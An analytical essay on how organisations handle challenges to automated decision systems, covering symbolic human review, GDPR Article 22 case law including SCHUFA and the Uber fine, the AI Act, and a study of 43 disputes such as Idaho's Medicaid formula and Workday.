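Studies of scandals mostly find warnings that failed, because organisations that heed a warning rarely face a public inquiry. Suppose 100 organisations receive a serious warning about their software and 90 act on it. Of the other ten, three end up in national scandals. All three inquiries would find that managers ignored the warning, even though 90 of the 100 organisations acted on theirs. Those 90 may also have had steep hierarchies and ambitious managers, so finding these features in all three scandals doesn't prove that they caused the scandals.

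In Amsterdam, by comparison, the responsible city politician ended a welfare project after its model performed poorly in a trial. The city had spent several years developing the model, Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the project in a joint investigation in 2025. In early tests the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens, and the developers adjusted it to reduce the difference. When they tried it on real applications for three months in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

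Staff knew before the trial what they would measure, and the results went to someone who could stop the project. The city had invested money and pride in Smart Check, but it hadn't yet used it to collect any debts, so it had nobody to repay. The childcare benefits affair had also made Dutch politicians unusually afraid of another scandal. We can't tell from one case which of these factors mattered most. But the Post Office's behaviour in 2013 suggests that the cost of acting was important, since the same managers acted only on the inexpensive part of Clarke's warning.

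### What carries over to machine learning

Neither Robodebt, which used division to calculate debts, nor Horizon, an accounting system with bugs, learned from data. Managers of any software could have the same reasons for not acting, such as the fear of having to repay people. People challenging its output could also have the same difficulty as the subpostmasters in obtaining records that a supplier holds.

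A successful appeal provides different evidence about a risk model than about debts based on averaging. Once a tribunal had held that averaging couldn't prove a debt, its reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging alone. A risk model, however, will always get some people wrong, so if the supplier says that 80 per cent of its flags are correct, an agency can truthfully describe one overturned decision as an expected mistake.

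To show that the model is worse than the supplier claims, someone has to examine many cases together. If the claim were accurate, a random sample of 100 flags would contain about 20 wrong ones, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or four. Finding 24 would be consistent with the claim, but 30 would be good evidence against it. Appeals aren't a random sample of flags, so even 30 successful appeals out of 100 wouldn't settle whether the claim is accurate. The agency is usually the only party that can draw a random sample, and its managers may not want to know the result.

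A system can also change while people are still disputing it. Horizon changed slowly, with new versions in 2010 and 2017. When Williams began hearing evidence in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, his working assumption was that the current version was far more robust than earlier ones. The Inquiry now has evidence from Fujitsu and serving postmasters that may undermine this. A supplier that retrains a model every few months can blame an earlier version much more often. To challenge the decision, someone who lost a benefit under that version would still need the agency to have kept it.

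## Why can a review procedure exist and change so little, and can law prevent it?

People with Robodebt debts could go to a tribunal, and parents in the Hawaii case could lodge objections with the Dutch benefits office. Both organisations kept their review procedures throughout and could have cited them as a safeguard. Two theories from American sociology help explain why organisations set up such procedures and keep them for years even when they have little effect.

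### Meyer and Rowan on decoupling

In a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan asked why organisations that do very different work have such similar departments, job titles and procedures. They argued that many organisations adopt these structures because the people they depend on expect to see them. The usual explanation had been that the structures help managers coordinate the work.

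1. People come to share an idea of what a properly run organisation has, such as a safety officer or an appeals process. Meyer and Rowan called these ideas myths, because people take their value for granted whether or not anyone has checked it.
2. An organisation that adopts the expected procedure looks responsible. Governments fund it and customers trust it, so it benefits even if the procedure does nothing for the quality of its work.
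3. The procedure then conflicts with the daily work, because following it properly takes time and money. Outsiders may also expect incompatible things, such as careful decisions and quick ones.
4. The organisation keeps the procedure but works much as it did before. This lasting gap is decoupling. Managers avoid inspecting it closely, and everyone assumes in good faith that their colleagues are doing their jobs.

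Suppose a newspaper reports that Dana's agency has stopped people's benefits by mistake, and the agency announces that a caseworker will review every stop. Reviewing 2,000 stops a month would take 1,000 hours at half an hour each, but only 22 hours at forty seconds each. If the agency never hires more caseworkers, it will end up with forty-second reviews, even if nobody planned to deceive anyone. Its annual report can still truthfully state that an employee reviewed every stop.

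If Meyer and Rowan are right, organisations will introduce human review when outsiders start to expect it, even if their software makes few mistakes. They will count the reviews but seldom the errors that reviewers catch, and the share of wrong decisions will hardly change. An agency would provide evidence against the theory if it hired enough staff, checked a random sample of reviewed cases and cut its wrong decisions from 100 in every 1,000 to 40. Amsterdam's trial of Smart Check fits the theory poorly, since the city measured whether its model worked and then stopped using it.

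Staff can also follow a procedure faithfully without achieving its purpose. In South Africa's grant appeals, the second bank check took place as planned but couldn't establish whose money was in the account. In a 2012 article, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished this problem from the one Meyer and Rowan had described, in which staff don't follow the procedure at all. Closer supervision would help an agency whose caseworkers skip reviews, but it would not have helped the South African applicants.

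### Edelman on how procedures become compliance

Meyer and Rowan saw the law as one source of the expectations that organisations try to satisfy. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued that organisations also influence what the law comes to require. She developed this theory from the early 1990s by studying how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

The Act banned discrimination at work but left it fairly unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers created structures that outsiders could see, such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures. Personnel managers recommended grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits before the courts had given them much reason to. Staff who handled complaints often treated alleged discrimination as a personality clash or poor management, so nobody decided whether the employer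 had broken the law.

Employers then cited these structures in court. In Edelman's account, judges at first mentioned them, later treated them as relevant, and eventually inferred from their existence that the employer had complied with the law, without examining whether they worked. In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence to some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct it and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the complaints procedure. Each success in court gives other employers a reason to copy the procedure. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the law gets part of its content from the organisations it regulates.

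In 2011 Edelman and colleagues published a study of about a thousand federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to accept employers' procedures without looking into them. Some of those procedures may have been good, in which case a judge could have been right to accept them. The rulings also exclude disputes that people settled or never took to court.

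Evidence suggests that visible structures can have real effects. A 2006 study of 708 American workplaces by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that diversity training had little effect on who became a manager, but women and Black employees made gains after companies made a person or committee responsible for progress on diversity. An employer could have adopted any of these measures for show, so the motive for creating a structure doesn't determine whether it will work.

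Applied to human review, Edelman's theory predicts that organisations will respond to a vague duty to provide "meaningful" review with policies, training certificates and a box where reviewers confirm that they considered the case. It also predicts that courts and regulators will gradually accept these as proof that the duty has been met. Evidence against the theory would include judges repeatedly asking what reviewers had done and ruling against organisations with good paperwork but poor reviews.

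Legislators could have a regulator inspect the work to close the gap that Meyer and Rowan describe. But if Edelman is right, the inspectors may end up checking the paperwork instead.

### Where Article 22 places the human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

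If an employee takes part before a decision is made, the decision can fall outside Article 22 altogether because it is no longer solely automated. If software decides alone under the contract or consent exception, the affected person can ask for human intervention afterwards. An organisation that involves an employee before the decision may therefore avoid having to provide one afterwards.

This gives organisations a reason to want quick reviews. If 22 hours of approvals a month were enough for all 2,000 stops to count as human decisions, Dana's agency could avoid Article 22 in about a fiftieth of the time it would take to read the files. Dana would then lose the article's right to contest, though she could still appeal under benefits law. The word "solely" in Article 22 is ambiguous in the way Edelman described.

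European regulators tried to close this loophole in guidelines they revised in 2018. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, or "not merely symbolic", as Zwenne (2022) summarised the requirement in Dutch lecture slides on profiling. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't specify how much time she needs, or whether she may have a target for agreeing with the software.

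The right to contest is even less specific. Article 22 doesn't require an independent reviewer, a deadline or written reasons, so an organisation could give Dana's objection to the same caseworker for another forty seconds. Many people also don't know they have these rights. In a Dutch survey, nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

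In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice made it somewhat easier to challenge an automated decision. After an automated credit check, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation clear enough to support a challenge, and that a complicated formula was not enough. The judgment concerned what the customer must be told, so it had little bearing on what a reviewer must do with the challenge.

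### SCHUFA and scores that nearly decide

In many decisions, one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. Citing trade secrecy, SCHUFA explained only in general terms how it calculated scores. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

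That argument would have left the applicant with nobody to question effectively, because SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The Court also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if the affected person never objects.

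The SCHUFA judgment makes it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign the refusal. A court now has to consider how far the result depended on the score. The German court that referred the dispute had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

But the Court of Justice did not say how strong the influence has to be, and a high refusal rate doesn't by itself show how much staff rely on the score. If a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores, its staff may be copying the scores, or they may have found the same unpaid debts that lowered them. A better test, which the judgment doesn't require, would give staff files that are identical except for the score. If they refused 90 of 100 applicants when the score was low and only 20 when it was high, the score would account for 70 of the 90 refusals.

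SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own. That may be accurate, but a bank would also want its lending policy to state this after the judgment, whatever its staff do. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations. Applicants may therefore get better evidence about the score, but they would still need evidence from the bank about how its employees used it.

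### The Uber and Ola rulings

A Dutch court had already looked closely at what human reviewers did. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that these drivers received notices of breach of contract and lost significant income.

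Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that it permanently removed a driver only after employees on a specialist team in Kraków had investigated and two of them had agreed. A lower court accepted this account in 2021. The appeal court did not, because Uber hadn't shown what the investigations involved or how well qualified the employees were, and hadn't spoken to the drivers in person. The appeal court found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court, 2023), so the decisions counted as solely automated.

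The lower court accepted Uber's review procedure as proof of compliance, but the appeal court required evidence that the reviews were real. The appeal ruling is evidence against a simple version of Edelman's theory. The law firm BDK Advokati concludes from the case that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The court also left it to Uber to supply that evidence, since a deactivated driver can't see how reviewers in Kraków work. Under this approach, a company that keeps no record of its reviewers' work is likely to lose. Companies may respond by having reviewers examine cases more thoroughly or just fill in more forms, and a later court would have to determine which they had done.

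In the other cases, the drivers wanted to know how the companies matched them with passengers, set prices and rated them. WageIndicator lists a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" among the information that drivers requested from Ola. The court classed several of these processes as automated decisions too. It ruled that trade secrets did not justify withholding information the drivers needed to understand these processes, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

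The drivers were suing for information, so these victories did not give them back their accounts. In the deactivation case, the court found that Uber had wrongly rejected three of the four drivers' requests. After Uber failed to comply, a court ordered it in October 2023 to pay two drivers 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 for each further day of delay, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) records.

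### The 825 million euro fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for other deactivations. A group of 171 French drivers had complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The French regulator received the complaint in 2020, and the case went to the AP because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

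The AP's summary, published by the European Data Protection Board as *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. The AP concluded that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them.

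According to the AP, Uber had no human review at all, rather than an inadequate one. "There was no human assessment here," the authority said in a statement quoted in *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026). The French regulator CNIL, which cooperated on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" (*Automated decisions*, 2026).

Uber disputes part of this, saying that it strongly disagrees with the decision and considers the fine disproportionate. The table compares its reply with the published findings. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* provides Uber's figures and its denial, and Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) gives the dates on which the practices ended.

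| Decision | What the AP found | Uber's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary suspension for suspected fraud | Software acted alone | Usually brief; the practice ended in 2021 |
| Temporary suspension for low ratings | Software acted alone | Current policies include human review and a way to dispute a suspension |
| Permanent deactivation for persistently low ratings | Software acted alone | Uber never automated permanent deactivation; it ended deactivations based on ratings in 2022 |
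| Permanent deactivation for fraud | Not among the published findings | A human reviewed every case |

The software flagged drivers for suspected fraud if, for example, they seemed to have taken a detour to raise the fare or accepted trips without intending to complete them. Both can have innocent explanations, such as a closed road. An employee might have learned the explanation in a few minutes by asking the driver. Even a short suspension would matter to a driver who had no income during it.

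Uber says that in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. The figure leaves out temporary suspensions and the other years, and the AP hasn't published a total. If it is right, it supports Uber's claim that the fine is too high, but review would also probably have taken little staff time. At two hours per driver, one employee could have examined all 126 cases in about six weeks. Reviewing every fraud suspension could have taken much longer.

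The fine is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent. Uber has appealed, and there is no final judicial decision, according to the AP's summary, which the European Data Protection Board published on 8 October 2026. Newman (2026) writes in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations* that the appeals could take several years. Ravia and Hammer (2026) note in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* that Uber is also still contesting fines of 10 million euros from 2023 and 290 million from 2024.

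The fine doesn't compensate the drivers. Sterling reports that PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action. The association's press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), describes the deactivations as automated and says drivers had no warning or opportunity to appeal.

Even if the fine survives, it will be a limited precedent for symbolic review, because the AP found that there was no review at all. A company that had an employee approve each deactivation in ten seconds could argue that its case was different. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the Amsterdam ruling and with the AP's view, as summarised by Mondaq, that an intervention must be effective and able to change the outcome. Mondaq traces this reasoning to SCHUFA. In draft guidance from 2025, the AP also proposed that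 reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use that authority when warranted.

A Dutch foundation, WIE International, wants to apply Article 22 to much more frequent decisions. In the collective action described in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, it claims that Uber's software unlawfully sets drivers' pay for each ride and assigns the rides. An employee could read 126 files a year, but nobody could usefully review each fare while a passenger waits. If the foundation wins, Uber might have to rely on one of the article's exceptions or let people review the pricing rules and disputed fares.

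### The AI Act and the UK's new rules

Under the GDPR, an organisation can avoid Article 22 by giving a human a real part in the decision. But the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems can apply even where a human formally makes the final decision, as the National Law Review points out. High-risk uses include recruitment, dismissal and decisions about public benefits.

Under the Act, the company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes being able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support.

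These duties address a reviewer's working conditions more directly than Article 22 does. "Support" could include enough time, though the Act doesn't specify any. It also doesn't prohibit managers from rewarding agreement with the software. A caseworker who understands automation bias may still approve a score if overriding it would count against her at her appraisal. More fundamentally, the researcher Ben Green doubts that people can perform the oversight such policies expect of them.

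Someone in Dana's position could ask for an explanation or complain to a regulator, but the AI Act doesn't give her a right to have the decision changed. The Act also covers only AI systems. Robodebt divided people's annual income by 26, which probably wouldn't count as AI, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to any automated decision with significant effects.

The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and benefits do not apply until 2 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether they change reviewers' work. Edelman's theory suggests that what organisations do before then is worth watching. If they mostly buy training courses and write oversight policies, courts and regulators may adopt a definition of compliance that the industry has already settled on.

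The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more permissive than EU law. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, explains that organisations can now rely on their legitimate interests to make automated decisions, which gives them more room to automate without consent or a contract. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about automated decisions and provide a way to contest them and obtain human review. The firm cautions that Uber's process wouldn't necessarily have been legal in the UK.

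The British Act writes the distinction between real and symbolic review into law. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. They could require that reviewers have enough time for each case, or declare a weak form of review sufficient.

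In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22, so that an organisation could decide by software alone even if a human could have made the decision. PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under this text. Allowing more automation would at least make organisations less tempted to pretend that a human had decided. But the affected person would depend more on review after the decision, where Article 22's requirements are vaguest.

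### Authority, time, information and incentives

The table compares how far each rule reaches the conditions under which a reviewer works.

| Rule | Authority | Time | Information | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22, text alone | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Reviewer must be able to change the decision | Not specified | Reviewer must consider all relevant data | Not specified |
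| SCHUFA judgment | Only through the score's influence on the result | Only indirectly | Only indirectly | Only indirectly |
| Amsterdam ruling on deactivation | Only through proof that the review was real | Only indirectly | Court considered qualifications and contact with drivers | Only indirectly |
| AP's fine | AP found no reviewer | AP found no reviewer | AP found no reviewer | AP found no reviewer |
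| AI Act | Required | Possibly part of "support" | Reviewer must be able to interpret the output | Training and awareness only |
| UK Act | Possibly part of "meaningful" | Possibly part of "meaningful" | Possibly part of "meaningful" | Possibly part of "meaningful" |

Authority and information are relatively easy to put into a rule, and an organisation can document both. It can show a court the job description that lets a caseworker override the score, and the screen where she can open a claimant's payslips. But if she has to decide 200 cases in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each and may never open the payslips.

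A fixed minimum review time would be simple to enforce but crude. Some mistakes are obvious in seconds, and a reviewer can leave a file open for ten minutes while she does something else. Incentives are even harder to regulate, because they include a supervisor's questions and the firing of a colleague as well as written targets. The case managers at naviHealth had authority to recommend more days of care, but they also had targets for how closely patients' stays matched the predicted length.

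Investigators can look for these pressures under existing law. Data protection authorities in the EU can order a company to provide the information they need for an investigation, which could include reviewers' workloads, targets and appraisals. A court can also order disclosure, as the Minnesota judge did for staff who made recommendations about UnitedHealth's post-acute care. In the Uber case, comparable records from Kraków could have shown how long the two employees spent on a driver's file, how often they disagreed with the software, and what happened to them when they did.

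## How do organisations resist outside challenges, and when do challenges succeed?

When the Dutch regulator fined Uber 825 million euros, the company disputed some of the facts, pointed out that it had already changed its practices, and appealed. Pi and colleagues looked for patterns in responses like these by following 43 disputes over AI systems from the first complaint to the latest known outcome.

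They started with 296 search results from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and added cases from the news and two earlier academic studies. Removing duplicates and unsuitable entries left 87 candidates. They kept the disputes in which identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when further ones revealed nothing new. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the checker found sources the first researcher had missed.

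Only 15 of the 43 cases fall under the study's bias and allocation heading, which covers decisions on matters such as benefits, grades and medical care. The rest concern topics such as facial recognition, chatbots, copyright and a data centre.

### Six responses to a challenge

Pi and colleagues sort the organisations' responses into six kinds. The table gives one case of each.

| Response | Case | What the organisation did | What happened |
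|---|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a fare | Argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity | A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him |
| Denying or downplaying harm | A Cruise self-driving taxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet | Left the dragging out of its first reports to regulators | California suspended its permit |
| Restricting routes of challenge | Campaigners sued Clearview AI under an Illinois law on biometric data | Argued that the law didn't apply to a New York company | The court rejected the argument |
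| Defending the algorithm | Detroit police arrested a pregnant woman after a false facial recognition match | Blamed "poor investigative work" rather than the technology | A judge dismissed major parts of her lawsuit, but the police changed some policies |
| Withholding information | Diode Ventures planned a data centre in Peculiar, Missouri | Required non-disclosure agreements that stopped elected representatives from telling residents the details | Residents blocked the project |
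| Conceding partially or late | The French data protection authority fined Amazon for its monitoring of workers | Continued the practice while appealing | The dispute was still open in 2026 |

Organisations often combine these responses. In 2016 Arkansas was using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received through Medicaid, and nearly half of them had their hours cut sharply. Officials called the algorithm "much more objective" than human assessors and pointed out that some people had gained hours. The state argued that people had to use the agency's own appeals before going to court, but the Arkansas Supreme Court rejected that argument. The state also made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting an audit of the whole system.

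A federal court eventually found that Arkansas had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes something away. Another lawsuit invalidated the algorithm, and the state replaced it in 2019. In a 2023 settlement, the state agreed to pay damages and to explain future cuts in detail.

Even weak arguments can protect an organisation if it makes enough of them. Suppose an agency raises five arguments, any of which would end the case if it succeeded, and the challengers have a 90 per cent chance of defeating each one. Their chance of defeating all five is only 59 per cent. If each argument takes eight months, the challengers will also need more than three years, during which people may go without care.

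### What successful challenges had in common

Pi and colleagues link the outcomes of challenges to five factors. Challengers tended to do better if they could trace a definite harm to a particular organisation, and if they formed a coalition that attracted publicity. Outcomes also depended on how much the organisation stood to lose by giving way, whether a court or regulator could enforce a decision, and how the challengers framed the problem.

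In December 2020, Stanford Health Care dropped an algorithm within days because it had left frontline junior doctors out of the first wave of Covid vaccinations. The doctors knew who had left them out, and the hospital could have staff allocate doses instead. Google employees had a much harder task when they protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Their protests attracted plenty of attention, but the contract prevented Google from withdrawing its services.

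A strong coalition can't make up for weak enforcement. European regulators fined Clearview AI a total of 95.7 million euros for its use of people's data, but the company has no base or assets in the EU and has largely avoided paying. Writers who accused the AI company Anthropic of using pirated books obtained a settlement of at least 1.5 billion dollars. Both challenges had good evidence and organised support, and Pi and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to the writers' access to a court that could enforce its decision.

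How a challenge is framed affects what an organisation has to change. If Dana asks only for her own benefit back, the agency can pay her and keep the matching rule. If 50 claimants with duplicate payroll entries complain together, the agency will find it harder to treat each case as an isolated mistake.

The importance of these factors changes during a dispute. Pi and colleagues find that challengers first need to establish who caused the harm, but enforcement matters most after they have won. Pi and colleagues also find that challengers who meet an obstacle often try a different argument.

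### The A-level grades that changed within days

In 2020 the pandemic prevented British students from taking their A-levels, the exams on which many university offers depend. Teachers assessed their students instead, and the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust the grades. The algorithm lowered nearly 40 per cent of them, and state schools suffered disproportionately. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the system "robust" and "dependable". Students protested and threatened legal action, and within days the government restored the teachers' grades.

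Thousands of students had received their results at the same time and knew which body had produced them. The government already had alternative grades on file, so it could change course without reassessing anyone. Restoring the higher grades presumably meant more students met the conditions of their university offers, but universities rather than Ofqual had to find places for them.

### Idaho's fourteen-year dispute

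The disabled people who challenged Idaho's Medicaid budgets also won, but the state had no finished replacement for its formula. Medicaid pays for adults with developmental disabilities to have support in their own homes instead of in an institution. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare used a formula to turn an assessment of each person's needs into an annual budget. The department had cut some budgets by as much as 42 per cent, according to the original complaint in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, filed in January 2012 and quoted by Courthouse News.

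The department initially claimed that the formula was a trade secret. The Associated Press (2016) reported that it later offered to disclose the formula to 12 residents if they promised to keep it secret, but they refused. Unlike a company, a state agency that sets Medicaid budgets has no obvious competitor that could copy its formula and take its sales. Disclosing the formula privately to 12 people also would not have helped anyone else check their budget.

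The plaintiffs' original complaint had already argued that the secret formula violated due process. Pi and colleagues write that the plaintiffs turned to due process after the trade-secret claim blocked them, but this was more a change of emphasis than a new argument. The change had a practical advantage because the plaintiffs couldn't prove the formula was inaccurate without seeing it, whereas the department's refusal to show it to them was itself evidence of an unfair procedure.

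A court order stopped the cuts and restored about 30 million dollars a year in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, represented about 4,000 people in the case, so the restored assistance averaged roughly 7,500 dollars a year for each person. In March 2016 the court found the formula unreliable and arbitrary. Three months later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) gave participants the right to inspect and copy the methods, software and data the department used to set their budgets.

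In a settlement that the court approved in January 2017, the department agreed to replace the formula. The two sides hoped to finish in about two years. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) explains why they did not finish in that time.

The department chose a commercial assessment called the SIS-A after a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers compared three tools. In 2021 the lawyers asked it to let participants see the manual. The department was willing, but the publisher refused. In 2023 a judge ruled that keeping the manual from people throughout their appeals "defies logic", the ACLU of Idaho reports. After losing this dispute, the publisher would no longer work with Idaho, so the department had to start looking for another tool, which delayed the replacement the plaintiffs had won in 2017.

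By then the department had also missed a June 2022 court deadline. In November 2024 the court appointed a special master, an independent person who helps the two sides carry out the settlement. In March 2025 Judge Lynn Winmill held the department in civil contempt, though he called part of its defence "a close call". He ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring, and remarked that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise settlements like this one.

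The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) describes the department as back "to square one" in January 2026. Lawmakers then cut payments to home-support providers by 21.8 million dollars. According to Spokane Public Radio's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026), some argued that earlier increases had been meant for expanded services and a new budget tool that never arrived. One provider warned that the cuts would force some businesses to close, while supporters noted that the rates would still be 33 per cent higher than four years before.

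Pi and colleagues classify this as strategic concession and delay, but the department had little financial reason to delay. Until the new system is ready, participants keep the highest budget they have had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. If the old cuts had stayed in force, nine years of delay after the settlement could have saved the state about $270 million at the 2016 rate. Waiting still burdens people whose needs have grown, because they have to show that they need more money for health or safety.

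### Whose decision was it at Workday?

When employers buy screening software, it can be hard to say who rejected an applicant, whereas nobody disputed that Idaho's department set the budgets. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) describes how Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. Mobley, who is Black, disabled and over 40, sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. Workday says its software evaluates qualifications and employers make the decisions. UnitedHealth similarly says doctors, rather than nH Predict, decide whether to pay for care.

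An employer could make the opposite argument. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, the software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications. She can truthfully say she never rejected the other 950, and the software company can truthfully say it had no power to hire them. Records of how many of the 950 files anyone opened would help settle who made the decision. In the Workday case, this argument is hypothetical because Mobley didn't sue the employers and they haven't had to explain how they used the software.

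In July 2024 the court rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency but allowed Mobley to argue that the company had acted as the employers' agent. The court let the claim proceed without deciding whether Workday was liable or whether its software had discriminated, so Pi and colleagues go too far when they write that it "ultimately rejected" Workday's defence. In 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action over age discrimination.

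In a lawsuit against Workday, Judge Rita Lin ruled in March 2026 that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive reports. These claims challenge practices that disadvantage a group, even unintentionally. On 22 June, Lin also allowed claims under California's discrimination law, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday had taken part in the misconduct from its headquarters in the state (ruling quoted in Miller (2026), *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). She revived one plaintiff's disability claim, which alleges that Workday's software screened for patterns of medical leave and treatment.

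Workday also won on some issues. In the same ruling, Lin dismissed a racial discrimination claim and the claims that treated Workday as a direct employer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss AI Discrimination Suit in California*. In May, another judge had declined to order Workday to hand over its bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that she held the data was protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had curated it. On 6 July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the age discrimination ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

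### What 43 public cases can't show

By Pi and colleagues' coding, organisations abandoned the system in eight of the 15 cases on bias and allocation. The eight include Idaho, although its old formula was still in use in March 2025, with the budget protection described above. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied disputes that had reached the news, the courts or public debate, so someone who appeals against an ordinary benefit decision is unlikely to see anything like that rate.

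Pi and colleagues' coding also differs between their text and their case table. The text gives Arkansas as an example of both restricting challenges and conceding partially, but the table records neither. By the table's rough count, organisations defended the algorithm in 20 of the 43 cases, more often than they gave any other response.

Public sources also rarely show what managers said to each other. Without internal records like those from the Robodebt and Horizon inquiries, an organisation struggling to build a replacement can look much like one that is stalling. In Idaho, Winmill, who had followed the dispute for 13 years, found that the department had made "serious and significant efforts" to comply.

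The five factors are plausible, but the study has no comparison group to test them against. Coalitions, for example, may be just as common in failed challenges as in successful ones. Pi and colleagues did include some failures, but they developed the factors from the same cases they use to illustrate them. Even if each factor were simply present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations and only about 1.3 cases for each, which is too few to establish how the factors interact.

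Some factors are also hard to judge independently of the outcome. Once an organisation has abandoned a system, it is easy to conclude that the organisation had a workable alternative. A better test would record the factors for every complaint made to one regulator over a year, before anybody knew the results, and then compare the successful and failed complaints.

### When a defence is legitimate

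An organisation that defends its software may be right, even when its critics succeed. Health New Zealand used a tool that prioritised patients for surgery partly by ethnicity, to correct existing inequities. Critics called it discriminatory. A review found the tool ethically justifiable, but in August 2024 the agency announced that it would drop it. Pi and colleagues record this as an abandonment, and code the agency as having defended the algorithm and downplayed harm.

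People who genuinely disagree about whether an algorithm has caused harm should still disagree after the full results are published. Suppose an algorithm like the one in Arkansas assesses 1,000 people. It cuts care by ten hours a week for 480 of them, adds three hours a week for 300, and leaves 220 unchanged. An official who mentions only the 300 is telling the truth, but total care has fallen by 3,900 hours a week. If the official published the results for all three groups, people could argue about whether the cuts were justified instead of whether they had happened.

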